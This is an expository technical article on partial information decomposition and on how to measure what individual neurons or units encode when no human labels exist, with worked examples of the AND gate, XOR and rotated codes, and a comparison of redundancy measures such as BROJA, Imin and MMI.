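# Measuring what individual units encode when no human-defined labels exist

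## What a unit encodes, and what is lost without labels

A neural network consists of many simple components that pass numbers to one another. A unit is any such component whose activity a researcher can record, such as an artificial neuron or an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones in a language model. For each input, the unit takes a value called its activation. What the unit encodes is what a researcher can infer from its activation about something else. In most studies, that is a label, a category that people have assigned to the input, such as the digit in an image or the part of speech of a word.

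Language models, though, learn from text that nobody has sorted in this way, and nobody has a full list of what they represent. Partial information decomposition (PID), a method from 2010, divides the information that several variables carry about another variable into shared, exclusive and joint parts. That other variable does not have to be a label, but something has to take the label's place, and the choice largely determines what a PID can reveal about a single unit.

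### A neuron for JavaScript

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a single neuron from Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to pick out JavaScript code. Their corpus held functions in several programming languages, each labeled with its language. They ranked the functions by how strongly the neuron responded and kept the top of the ranking until they had 16 million tokens (fragments of words or code), the size of the corpus's JavaScript portion. Then they compared this selection with the functions labeled JavaScript. The neuron's F1 score was 0.98. F1 combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that the selection includes, and a perfect score is 1. Another neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random draw.

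Removing the language labels from the corpus would leave both neurons' rankings of functions unchanged, but we could no longer compute the F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.09, because F1 requires correct answers to compare against. The second neuron's score of 0.09 also depended on which labels the corpus had. Based on the functions this neuron retrieved, Dravid and colleagues suggest that it fires on web-programming syntax more broadly, so a corpus with labels for web syntax might have given it a high score.

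Dravid and colleagues used no labels to find the first neuron. They searched for pairs of neurons in independently trained models whose activations rise and fall together on the same text. They needed labels only to compute the score for a named language. For the wider population of neurons, they relied on proxies because monosemanticity (one neuron, one feature) has no agreed operational definition.

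The usual selectivity scores have the labels built into their formulas. The class selectivity index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied to image classifiers is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ its mean activation on all the other classes. It runs from 0, the same average for every class, to 1, active for one class only. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a unit's activation and measures how well the ranking separates sentences with a given concept from the rest. Without classes there is nothing to average over in the first case and nothing to separate in the second.

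Selectivity also differs from information. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index. In their image classifiers, batch normalization (a technique that rescales activations during training) made units less selective but more informative about the classes.

### Entropy and mutual information in one example

Suppose a corpus contains four programming languages in equal amounts: JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Go. The language of a randomly drawn function is then a variable $T$ with four equally likely values. Its entropy, the average uncertainty about its value, is

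$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t) = 2 \text{ bits}$$

or two yes-or-no questions' worth. Unit A fires for JavaScript only. Unit B fires for JavaScript and Python.

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For T and A, it is $I(T;A) = H(T) - H(T|A)$. A fires a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. The rest of the time, three languages remain possible, which leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits. Since $H(T)$ is 2 bits, A carries 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. B always leaves two possible languages, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit. B therefore carries more information than A, even though its class selectivity index is 0.5 and A's is 1, the maximum.

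Conditional mutual information measures how much one unit adds when the other is already known. Knowing B leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning A as well identifies the function if B fired, but doesn't help if B was silent, because the function could still be Ruby or Go. On average 0.5 bits remain, so $I(T;A|B) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Together the two units carry 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, less than the sum of their separate values, 0.811 + 1 = 1.811, so on balance they overlap by 0.311 bits.

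All of this requires $T$. Without the language marks, A still has an entropy, which also happens to be 0.811 bits, but it depends only on how often A fires. A unit that fired at random a quarter of the time would have the same entropy and carry no information about the code.

### Four atoms, three equations

The overlap of 0.311 bits is a net figure, and classical information theory has no separate terms for its components. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this gap with two letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other holds the key, the message can be read only with both. If both letters hold the same plain text, the second adds nothing to the first.

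Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed the missing terms. The variable of interest is the target $T$, and the variables that carry information about it are the sources, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The information splits into four parts, or atoms:

- redundant information (Red), available from each source on its own
- information unique to source 1 (Unq₁), which source 2 does not have
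- information unique to source 2 (Unq₂), which source 1 does not have
- synergistic information (Syn), available only from the two together

Three equations tie the atoms to mutual information:

$$I(T;S_1,S_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$
$$I(T;S_1) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1$$
$$I(T;S_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_2$$

The simplest cases have a target of one bit, and the whole bit falls into a single atom.

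| Case | $I(T;S_1)$ | $I(T;S_2)$ | $I(T;S_1,S_2)$ | The bit is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied bit: both sources equal the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| One carrier: source 1 equals the target, source 2 never changes | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique to source 1 |
| XOR: the target is 1 when two coin flips differ, 0 when they match | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |

Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, explain the XOR case with two coins. An observer who learns that the first coin came up heads still faces even odds on the XOR, because the second coin may or may not match, whereas an observer who learns both coins knows the XOR with certainty.

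In these three cases, the equations determine all four atoms, provided no atom can be negative. For the copied bit, the total equals what each source carries alone, so unique information and synergy must both be zero. In most cases, three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns. For units A and B, a redundancy of 0.311 bits would mean that A has 0.5 bits of unique information, B has 0.689 bits, and there is no synergy. A redundancy of 0.811 bits would mean that A has no unique information, B has 0.189 bits, and synergy is 0.5 bits. Every redundancy value in between also fits the same three mutual informations.

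A partial information decomposition (PID) needs a redundancy measure, which is a formula for how much of the information is redundant. That amount then determines the other atoms. Researchers have not agreed on a measure; Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. So even with perfect labels and unlimited data, the amount of information unique to A is undefined until someone picks one.

The mutual informations alone don't determine the atoms, which separate unique, redundant and synergistic information. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which the target is three independent coin flips. Source 1 alone has the first flip, and both sources have the second. Source 1 also has the third flip XORed with a noise bit, and source 2 has the noise bit, so recovering the third flip takes both sources. One bit is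 therefore unique, one redundant and one synergistic. Source 1 carries 2 bits about the target, source 2 carries 1, and the pair carries 3. These three values would be the same if source 1 had two of the flips and source 2 had the other, with no redundancy or synergy.

Co-information, which is redundancy minus synergy, is zero for both arrangements. It can be computed without a redundancy measure, since it equals $I(T;S_1) + I(T;S_2) - I(T;S_1,S_2)$. (Williams and Beer use the opposite sign and call it interaction information.) Conditional mutual information is also ambiguous, because $I(T;S_1|S_2) = \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Syn}$. The 0.5 bits that A adds to B may be unique to A, or may be available only from A and B together.

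### Three or more sources

With a third source, "shared", "exclusive" and "joint" no longer cover all the possibilities. Williams and Beer describe every atom as a redundancy between synergies. Their atom {1}{23} is information available from source 1 alone and also from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from either 2 or 3 alone. For example, if unit 1 holds a bit, unit 2 holds a noise bit, and unit 3 holds the XOR of the two, then the bit in unit 1 belongs to this atom. The atom {12}{13}{23} is information that any two of the three sources can supply together but no single source can, as when a secret is split among three people so that any two can recover it.

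Gutknecht and colleagues derive the number of atoms for n sources as the Dedekind number for n, minus two. The Dedekind numbers are a sequence in combinatorics that grows faster than exponentially.

| Sources | Mutual informations | Atoms | Equations missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 | 151 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 | 7,548 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 | 7,828,289 |

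A redundancy measure has to fill the whole last column, which it can do in principle. With three sources, there are exactly 11 further redundancies to define (between a pair of sources, between one source and a pair, and so on), and once they have values, all 18 atoms can be calculated.

A layer of a network has hundreds or thousands of units, which is far too many for a full decomposition. According to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024), mathematicians know the Dedekind numbers only up to the ninth, so the number of atoms for ten units is unknown. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. They list four alternatives: compute only the atoms of interest, use a reduced decomposition, decompose small groups of units and aggregate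 the results, or settle for a single summary number. *Shannon observables* (2025) proves that one such summary, the average degree of redundancy over all atoms, follows from entropies alone and is the same under every redundancy measure. Each shortcut loses some information. An analysis by pairs, for example, cannot detect a bit that only three units together reveal.

### Mixed neurons and overlapping features

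PID describes how information is spread over units, not whether a unit mixes features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. "Mixing" can mean either polysemanticity or superposition, which are distinct. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a layer stores features along overlapping directions, which lets it hold more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and it is easy to assume superposition after seeing a polysemantic neuron.

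Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why that inference fails. Take two features with values $f_1$ and $f_2$, and two neurons, the first holding $f_1$ and the second $f_2$. In the plane of the two activations the features lie along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The directions become $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the activations become

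$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the inner product of the two directions is still zero, and projecting the activations onto the first direction recovers $f_1$ exactly. Polysemanticity here depends on which axes we use to read the activations, and the neurons are only one of many possible sets of axes.

Shi and colleagues adopt the definition of superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). The definition's first condition is that each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature's, which the rotated code does not meet. The second is that some decoder can recover the feature values to within a stated tolerance.

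One code that meets both represents two features with a single neuron whose activation is $f_1 - f_2$. Suppose each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second errs only when both are present and cancel out. It accounts for a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 95% when $p$ is 0.05, while the best linear decoder accounts for no more than half. So whether features count as in superposition at a given tolerance can depend on which decoders are allowed.

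Rotation does change a decomposition by neuron. If the two features are fair coin flips, then before the rotation neuron 1 carries the full bit about $f_1$ and neuron 2 carries none of it, so the bit is unique to neuron 1. After the rotation, each neuron carries half a bit about $f_1$, and only the pair carries the whole bit. The feature directions are still orthogonal, but the information is now assigned to different atoms of the decomposition. Information about a feature in several units is therefore not evidence of superposition.

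Both terms also presuppose a list of features, and Prieto and colleagues observe that researchers usually have no access to the true one. Whether two features count as unrelated depends on which list is chosen. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at words with two senses, such as "bank" for a financial institution and for the side of a river. A neuron that fires on both senses looks polysemantic if the list contains word senses, but ordinary if it contains word forms. Testing for senses requires sentences that somebody has sorted by sense, whereas testing for forms requires only the word itself, which is already in the text.

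### What can take the label's place

PID has the same dependence in a stricter form, because it requires a target, and its atoms change with the target even when the variables stay the same. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, a variable has three equally likely values. One unit fires only for the first value, and another fires only for the second. With the three-valued variable as the target, the two units carry a third of a bit of synergy on Williams and Beer's measure. If one of the units is the target instead and the other two variables are the sources, the synergy is zero, because the three-valued variable already determines what each unit does.

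Without labels, one option is to use the unit's own output as the target. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) does this for neurons in a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and later recalls them. The sources are the signal a neuron receives from the other neurons and the pattern it is supposed to learn. The neuron's entropy then splits into the four atoms plus a remainder that the sources don't explain. This shows where the neuron's activity comes from, which is not quite the same as what it stands for.

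A unit's mutual information can also be measured with the input itself, such as an image. In a network without noise, the input determines every activation, so a unit's mutual information with the complete input equals the unit's entropy, whatever the unit responds to. A cat detector and an arbitrary scrambling of the pixels can therefore get the same score. The measurement becomes useful when researchers ask how several units share the information, or split the input into parts.

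A third option is to use the units' own future as the target. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) analyzes language models with integrated information decomposition (ΦID), an extension of PID in which the past of two units is the source and their joint future is the target. This requires no assumptions about what the text means. But ΦID measures how the units' activity predicts their later activity, so a high value does not show what the activity is about.

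The model's answer can also serve as the target. It is the closest substitute for a human label because it is one of a limited number of outcomes, but the category comes from the model, and wrong answers count as much as right ones. The remaining option is to use features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. This produces a list of candidate features where people had none, but the dictionary's faults affect everything measured afterwards.

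Some measures use no target. The search for matching neurons in different models compares the neurons' activations with each other. Dravid and colleagues also score a neuron by how its output weights line up with the model's vocabulary, assuming that a neuron whose weights line up mainly with a few tokens probably has one meaning. That score needs neither input text nor labels. Other methods measure how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another. The O-information, one of the summary numbers on Riedl and Rosas's list, measures the net balance between redundancy and synergy in a group of variables without treating any of them as the target.

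### Information present and information used

Everything so far concerns what an observer could learn from a unit, but the rest of the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of AI models, makes this point about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it may be a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

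*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict the right candidate from a language model's final layer, using only trials on which the model had picked the wrong one. In one setting the probe was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the right answer was still readable just before the output even though the model gave a different one.

Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Earlier intervention studies reviewed in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the model's behaviour. A unit's class selectivity need not match its importance either. Morcos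 and colleagues ablated units (switched them off) one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. The correlation was 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks that classify small colour photographs, where more selective units tended to matter less.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first requires that some decoder predict the feature better with the activations than without them. The second requires reading the feature to a stated accuracy, the third identifying its direction, and the fourth replacing the activations with a reconstruction that preserves the model's behaviour. The fifth requires that an intervention on the feature change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth that the explanation predict cases it was not fitted to. Mutual information above zero establishes the first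 level. A PID adds detail at that level by describing how the information is distributed over units.

How units share a bit affects how to interpret an ablation. If two units hold copies of the same bit, switching off either one may do no harm, even when the network relies on the bit completely. If the bit is the XOR of two units, switching off either one destroys it, even though neither unit alone carried any information about it. An ablation that does no damage can therefore mean either that the unit is idle or that another unit holds a copy.

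## Competing definitions of redundancy, compared on small examples

Whether two units hold copies of the same bit is a question about redundant information, and the answer depends on how redundancy is measured. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Under some measures, all the information each input carries about the output is redundant, but under another, equally permissible measure, all of it is unique.

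### The AND gate

Let the inputs $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the output be the target $T$. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If the first input is 0, the output must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If the first input is 1, the output equals the second input, which leaves 1 bit. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the first input carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, so does the second. The two together determine the output and carry all 0.811 bits. The co-information is

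$$0.311 + 0.311 - 0.811 = -0.189$$

which means that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits. Redundancy itself can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits without making any atom negative.

| Redundancy measure | Redundant | Unique to input 1 | Unique to input 2 | Synergistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest possible redundancy | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| $I_{dep}$ | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
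| BROJA, $I_{min}$ and minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

If the inputs were neurons and the output a property of a text, two researchers using different definitions of redundancy could analyze the same data without mistakes and get different results. The first could report that each neuron has 0.311 bits that the other neuron lacks, and the second that neither neuron has any.

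In the AND gate, an input of 0 proves that the output is 0. Both inputs are 0 a quarter of the time, and either one alone is then enough to determine the output, which looks like redundancy. But the inputs are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, distinguishes source redundancy, which requires the sources to be correlated, from mechanistic redundancy, which can occur between independent sources because they relate to the target in similar ways. Any redundancy in this AND gate is mechanistic, so the measures disagree about how much mechanistic redundancy to count.

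### How the measures work

Minimum mutual information (MMI) is the simplest definition. It sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(T;S_1)$ and $I(T;S_2)$, as if the stronger source always contained everything the weaker one carries about $T$. The two inputs of an AND gate carry equal amounts of information about the output, so MMI counts all the information each input carries on its own as redundant.

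Williams and Beer's original measure, $I_{min}$, makes the same comparison separately for each value of the target. The specific information that a source $S$ provides about a value $t$ is

$$I(S;t) = \sum_s p(s|t)\log_2\frac{p(t|s)}{p(t)}$$

and $I_{min}$ takes the smaller of the two sources' figures for each $t$, then averages over $t$. In the AND gate, each input provides 1 bit about an output of 1 and 0.082 bits about an output of 0. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits.

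The best-known objection to $I_{min}$ uses an even simpler target, the pair of inputs itself. Harder and colleagues made the argument, which Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) recount in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*. Suppose the two sources are independent coin flips and the target is both flips. Each source reveals only its own flip, yet $I_{min}$ counts 1 bit as redundant because each source provides 1 bit about every value of the target. It treats equal amounts of information as the same information. Harder and colleagues therefore proposed the identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is the pair of sources. Since the two flips are independent, their mutual information is zero, and so their redundancy should be zero too.

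BROJA, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, has this property. It keeps the relation between each source and the target fixed but lets the relation between the sources vary. Redundancy is the largest co-information among all the joint distributions this allows. When an AND gate outputs 0, each input is 1 a third of the time, but the two are never 1 together. BROJA can rearrange these cases so that the inputs are always equal. Each input then duplicates the other, so all 0.311 bits are redundant. With the two coin flips, the target determines both sources, so there is nothing to rearrange and redundancy is zero.

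BROJA's treatment of the gate has a rationale in decision theory. Someone who can read only one source, and must make a decision whose outcome depends on the target, cares only about how that source relates to the target. BROJA assigns source 1 no unique information exactly when adding noise to source 2 could produce readings that relate to the target in the same way as source 1's.

$I_{dep}$, by James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield, defines unique information first instead. It takes models of the three variables that preserve only some of the pairwise relations, adds the relation between source 1 and the target to each, and measures how much the sources' joint information about the target increases. The smallest increase across all starting models is source 1's unique information. For the AND gate, the resulting redundancy equals the mutual information the inputs would have if they were related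 only through the output. Inputs drawn independently given the output would agree two thirds of the time, so their mutual information would be 0.082 bits.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) uses this last quantity alone as its redundancy measure for two sources. The measure has an explicit formula and needs no search over distributions. But *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) points out that synergy can then be negative. In its example, the two sources are identical and each matches a fair target bit 90% of the time. Each source carries 0.531 bits about the target. Under the formula, only 0.320 of those bits are redundant and the other 0.211 are unique to that source, even though the other source duplicates it exactly.

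The shared-exclusions measure allows negative atoms on purpose. Its redundancy is the information that two observers, one for each source, have in common. If the sources take the values $s_1$ and $s_2$, both observers know that $S_1 = s_1$ or $S_2 = s_2$, and redundancy is the average of

$$\log_2\frac{p(t \mid S_1=s_1 \text{ or } S_2=s_2)}{p(t)}$$

Matthias and colleagues use an XOR gate to explain how redundancy becomes negative. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the output is 0. Each observer sees one input, and both know that at least one input is 0. Three combinations remain possible, and only one of them gives an output of 0. The shared knowledge is misleading because it lowers the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1/3, so it contributes $\log_2(2/3) = -0.585$ bits. The same happens for every combination of inputs. Since each input alone carries zero bits about the output, each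 must have +0.585 bits of unique information to cancel the shared part. The remaining 0.415 bits are synergy.

For the AND gate, the shared knowledge raises the probability of the actual output when the inputs match and lowers it slightly when they differ. The average redundancy is 0.123 bits, and none of the averaged atoms is negative.

### One segment for all nonnegative decompositions

Van Santen and colleagues (November 2026) show how most of these measures relate to one another. Write $C$ for the co-information, and let $U_1$ be the smaller of $I(T;S_1)$ and $I(T;S_1|S_2)$, with $U_2$ the same for source 2. Then every decomposition with two sources has the form

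$$\mathrm{Red} = \max(C,0) + \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Syn} = \max(-C,0) + \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Unq}_i = U_i - \delta$$

The only free parameter is $\delta$, called the overlap. The atoms are all nonnegative exactly when $\delta$ lies between 0 and the smaller of $U_1$ and $U_2$, so the nonnegative decompositions form a line segment. Increasing $\delta$ by 0.1 bits lowers each unique atom by 0.1 bits and raises redundancy and synergy by 0.1 bits each.

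Goodwell and Kumar had already identified the two ends of the segment. Van Santen and colleagues add the overlap and the order of the measures. They prove that on every distribution, $I_{dep}$ has at least as much overlap as the zero end, BROJA at least as much as $I_{dep}$, and MMI at least as much as BROJA. $I_{min}$ lies between BROJA and MMI. Each of the measures they order this way is the largest co-information (or zero, if that is negative) over some set of reference distributions, and the order follows because the sets are nested. $I_{dep}$ retains more about the original distribution than BROJA does, and MMI retains only the two mutual informations. Retaining less allows a larger set of reference distributions, so the maximum can only rise or stay the same.

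Some claims hold anywhere on the segment:

- If the co-information is positive, there is at least that much redundancy. If it is negative, there is at least that much synergy.
- The source with more information about the target has unique information of at least the difference, $I(T;S_1) - I(T;S_2)$ if source 1 is the stronger.

The weaker source has no unique information at the MMI end of the segment, so whether it has any depends on the measure, unless the segment shrinks to a point. The segment shrinks to a point when one source carries no information about the target on its own, or none beyond what the other carries. The equations alone were enough to decompose the copied bit, the single carrier and the XOR gate because all three meet one of these conditions.

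Unit A fires only for JavaScript, and unit B fires for JavaScript or Python. A's unique information about the language ranges from 0 to 0.5 bits, depending on the definition. BROJA and $I_{dep}$ both give 0.5 bits, because the language determines whether each unit fires, which leaves only one joint distribution to consider. $I_{min}$ gives 0.25 bits and MMI gives 0. Both matched BROJA on the AND gate, so definitions that agree on one example can differ on another.

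Reports that redundancy and synergy coexist deserve some suspicion for the same reason. In 800 random distributions that Van Santen and colleagues generated, BROJA gave values above a tiny threshold for both atoms in 91–100% of cases, depending on how they drew the distributions. Software adds further error. The BROJA routine in the package dit stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the optimum in 24–65% of those distributions. In the worst case it stopped 0.21 bits short, which is large compared with the 0.311-bit length of the AND gate's whole segment.

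### The rotated code

This example reuses the two features that a 45-degree rotation spreads over two neurons. Up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, neuron 1 holds $f_1 - f_2$ and neuron 2 holds $f_1 + f_2$. Both features are fair coin flips, and the target is $f_1$.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Which neuron reveals $f_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neuron 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | neuron 1 |
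| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | neuron 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | neuron 2 |

When neuron 1 is nonzero, which happens half the time, it determines the value of $f_1$. Otherwise, both values are equally likely, so neuron 1 carries 0.5 bits about $f_1$. Neuron 2 determines the value when it is 0 or 2, also half the time, and so also carries 0.5 bits. Together they carry 1 bit, so the co-information is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

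Zero co-information could mean that there is no redundancy or synergy and each neuron has 0.5 bits of unique information, which is the result the shared-exclusions measure gives. Zero co-information could also mean that redundancy and synergy cancel. BROJA, $I_{min}$ and MMI all give 0.5 bits of each and no unique information. $I_{dep}$ is halfway between these two results, with 0.25 bits in each of the four atoms.

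The table of activations shows that exactly one neuron reveals $f_1$ on any given input, so it seems natural to credit that neuron. BROJA does not take into account which neuron reveals $f_1$ on which input. Each neuron reveals $f_1$ half the time and gives no information about it otherwise, so someone who could read only one would have no reason to prefer either. In BROJA's reference distribution, both neurons reveal $f_1$ on the same inputs. This cannot happen in this code, since no feature values make neuron 1 equal 1 and neuron 2 equal 2.

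So "how much does neuron 1 encode that neuron 2 doesn't?" has at least two reasonable readings here, with answers of 0.5 bits and zero. The choice of measure doesn't affect how much information an observer of both neurons loses when neuron 1 is removed. That loss is $I(T;S_1|S_2) = 0.5$ bits, which under every measure is the sum of neuron 1's unique information and the synergy.

Units can be correlated without being redundant about the target. The neurons' activations here share one bit of mutual information, but that bit is about whether the two features are equal, which on its own doesn't help predict $f_1$.

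Here is the redundancy, in bits, for the examples so far.

| Measure | AND gate | XOR gate | Two coin flips | Units A and B | Rotated code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| $I_{dep}$ | 0.082 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.25 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| $I_{min}$ | 0.311 | 0 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.5 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.458 | 0 |

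The top row never adds redundancy or synergy beyond what the co-information requires, but it fails when both sources contain a copy of one coin flip, each source also contains a separate flip of its own, and the target is the shared flip together with the XOR of the other two. One bit is plainly redundant and one plainly synergistic. They cancel in the co-information, so the top row shows neither and assigns one unique bit to each source. MMI gets this case right but gets the two coin flips wrong. In both cases each source carries 1 bit about the target and the pair carries 2, so no measure that uses only these three numbers can get both right.

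### Properties that cannot hold together

One might hope that a better formula will eventually satisfy everybody. Several theorems rule this out.

The first is by Rauh and colleagues, and Matthias and colleagues have since strengthened it. The three sources are two independent coin flips and their XOR, and the target is all three values together. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy because any two of the values determine the third. So if no atom is negative, at least two of the sources must share information about the target. But any two sources are independent, and knowing both amounts to knowing the target, so the identity property requires them to share none.

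Matthias and colleagues show that the contradiction requires only the weak form of the identity property, which concerns independent sources. It also requires re-encoding invariance, which the original proof assumed without stating. Under this assumption, relabeling the values of a variable leaves the atoms unchanged. The conflict arises with any number of sources from three upward, but not with two, where BROJA has all three properties.

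A defender of PID could reply that the identity property was always contentious. The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues does without it. They ask for three things that ordinary mutual information already has: nonnegativity, re-encoding invariance and a chain rule. The chain rule requires that redundancy about a two-part target can be added up in steps:

$$\mathrm{Red}(T_1,T_2) = \mathrm{Red}(T_1) + \mathrm{Red}(T_2|T_1)$$

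No measure has all three properties, even with only two sources. The proof again uses two independent coin flips, $S_1$ and $S_2$, as the sources. The target consists of $S_1$ and the XOR of the two flips.

The redundancy about $S_1$ is zero because source 2 carries no information about it. Once $S_1$ is known, source 1 adds no information about the XOR, so the redundancy about the XOR given $S_1$ is also zero. The total is 0 bits.

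If we now start with the XOR, the redundancy is zero because neither source alone carries any information about it. Once the XOR is known, each source determines $S_1$, so they share 1 bit, which brings the total to 1 bit.

Both calculations use the same target and differ only in the order of its parts. Any two of the three properties, nonnegativity, the chain rule and invariance, are compatible. $I_{min}$ is nonnegative and invariant, and shared exclusions satisfy the chain rule and invariance. Matthias and colleagues also construct a measure that is nonnegative and obeys the chain rule, but its atoms depend on the order of the target's parts.

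Lyu and colleagues draw a more drastic conclusion from the two flips and their XOR. They keep nonnegative redundancy and the weak identity property, which together imply that each source has one bit that neither of the others has alone but that the other two can supply together. These three one-bit atoms add up to 3 bits, but the system holds only 2.

They compare this with a system of nine bits in three separate XOR triples. Each source receives one bit from every triple, and the target consists of source 1's bit from the first triple, source 2's from the second and source 3's from the third. These three bits are independent, so the total is 3 bits. The same reasoning gives the same atoms as before. If identical atoms can go with totals of 2 and 3 bits, no formula can recover the total from the atoms. The decomposition of the three-source system is then inconsistent with those of its two-source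 subsystems, where the atoms add up to the total.

In a follow-up, *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), the same researchers attribute the problem to the list of atoms itself, not the choice of axioms. They assign each bit of the target to an atom according to which groups of sources can recover it. That rule already includes much of the identity property, though, and a measure that doesn't follow the rule avoids the problem. $I_{min}$ finds 1 bit shared by all three sources in both systems. The rest, 1 bit in the first system and 2 in the second, is available from any two sources together. The atoms therefore differ between the systems, and the totals are correct. However, $I_{min}$ reports a shared bit among independent sources, which is the result Harder and colleagues objected to.

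### Ways to respond

The obvious response is to give up one of the properties. Matthias and colleagues consider re-encoding invariance the hardest to give up, since our uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. They are more willing to give up the chain rule. BROJA violates it but has a clear meaning in terms of decisions, which may matter more. They see the identity property as expressing one of several reasonable ideas of redundancy. If redundancy means shared knowledge, two observers who each see a different coin flip do share something, because both know that one or the other of two statements is true.

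Others accept negative atoms, which can naturally be interpreted as misinformation. Matthias and colleagues argue that anyone proposing such a measure must justify it, and they show that allowing negative atoms is not enough to preserve the chain rule. A measure that satisfies both the chain rule and re-encoding invariance must also break one of two basic rules: a source with no information about the target shares no information about it with other sources, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. The shared-exclusions measure breaks the first rule, as its value of −0.585 bits for the XOR gate shows. For a neuron, this would mean reporting a nonzero redundant atom even though the neuron's activation is independent of the target.

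Kolchinsky drops the requirement that the atoms add up. He defines redundancy as the most information about the target that a source can carry while being no more informative than any of the actual sources, where "more informative" means more useful for every decision about the target. He separately defines union information, which is the information that at least one source provides. He argues that redundancy and union information need not determine each other, unlike the sizes of an intersection and a union in set theory. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information. They argue that any information in source 1 is either also in source 2 or not, so the redundant and unique parts should sum to all the information in source 1.

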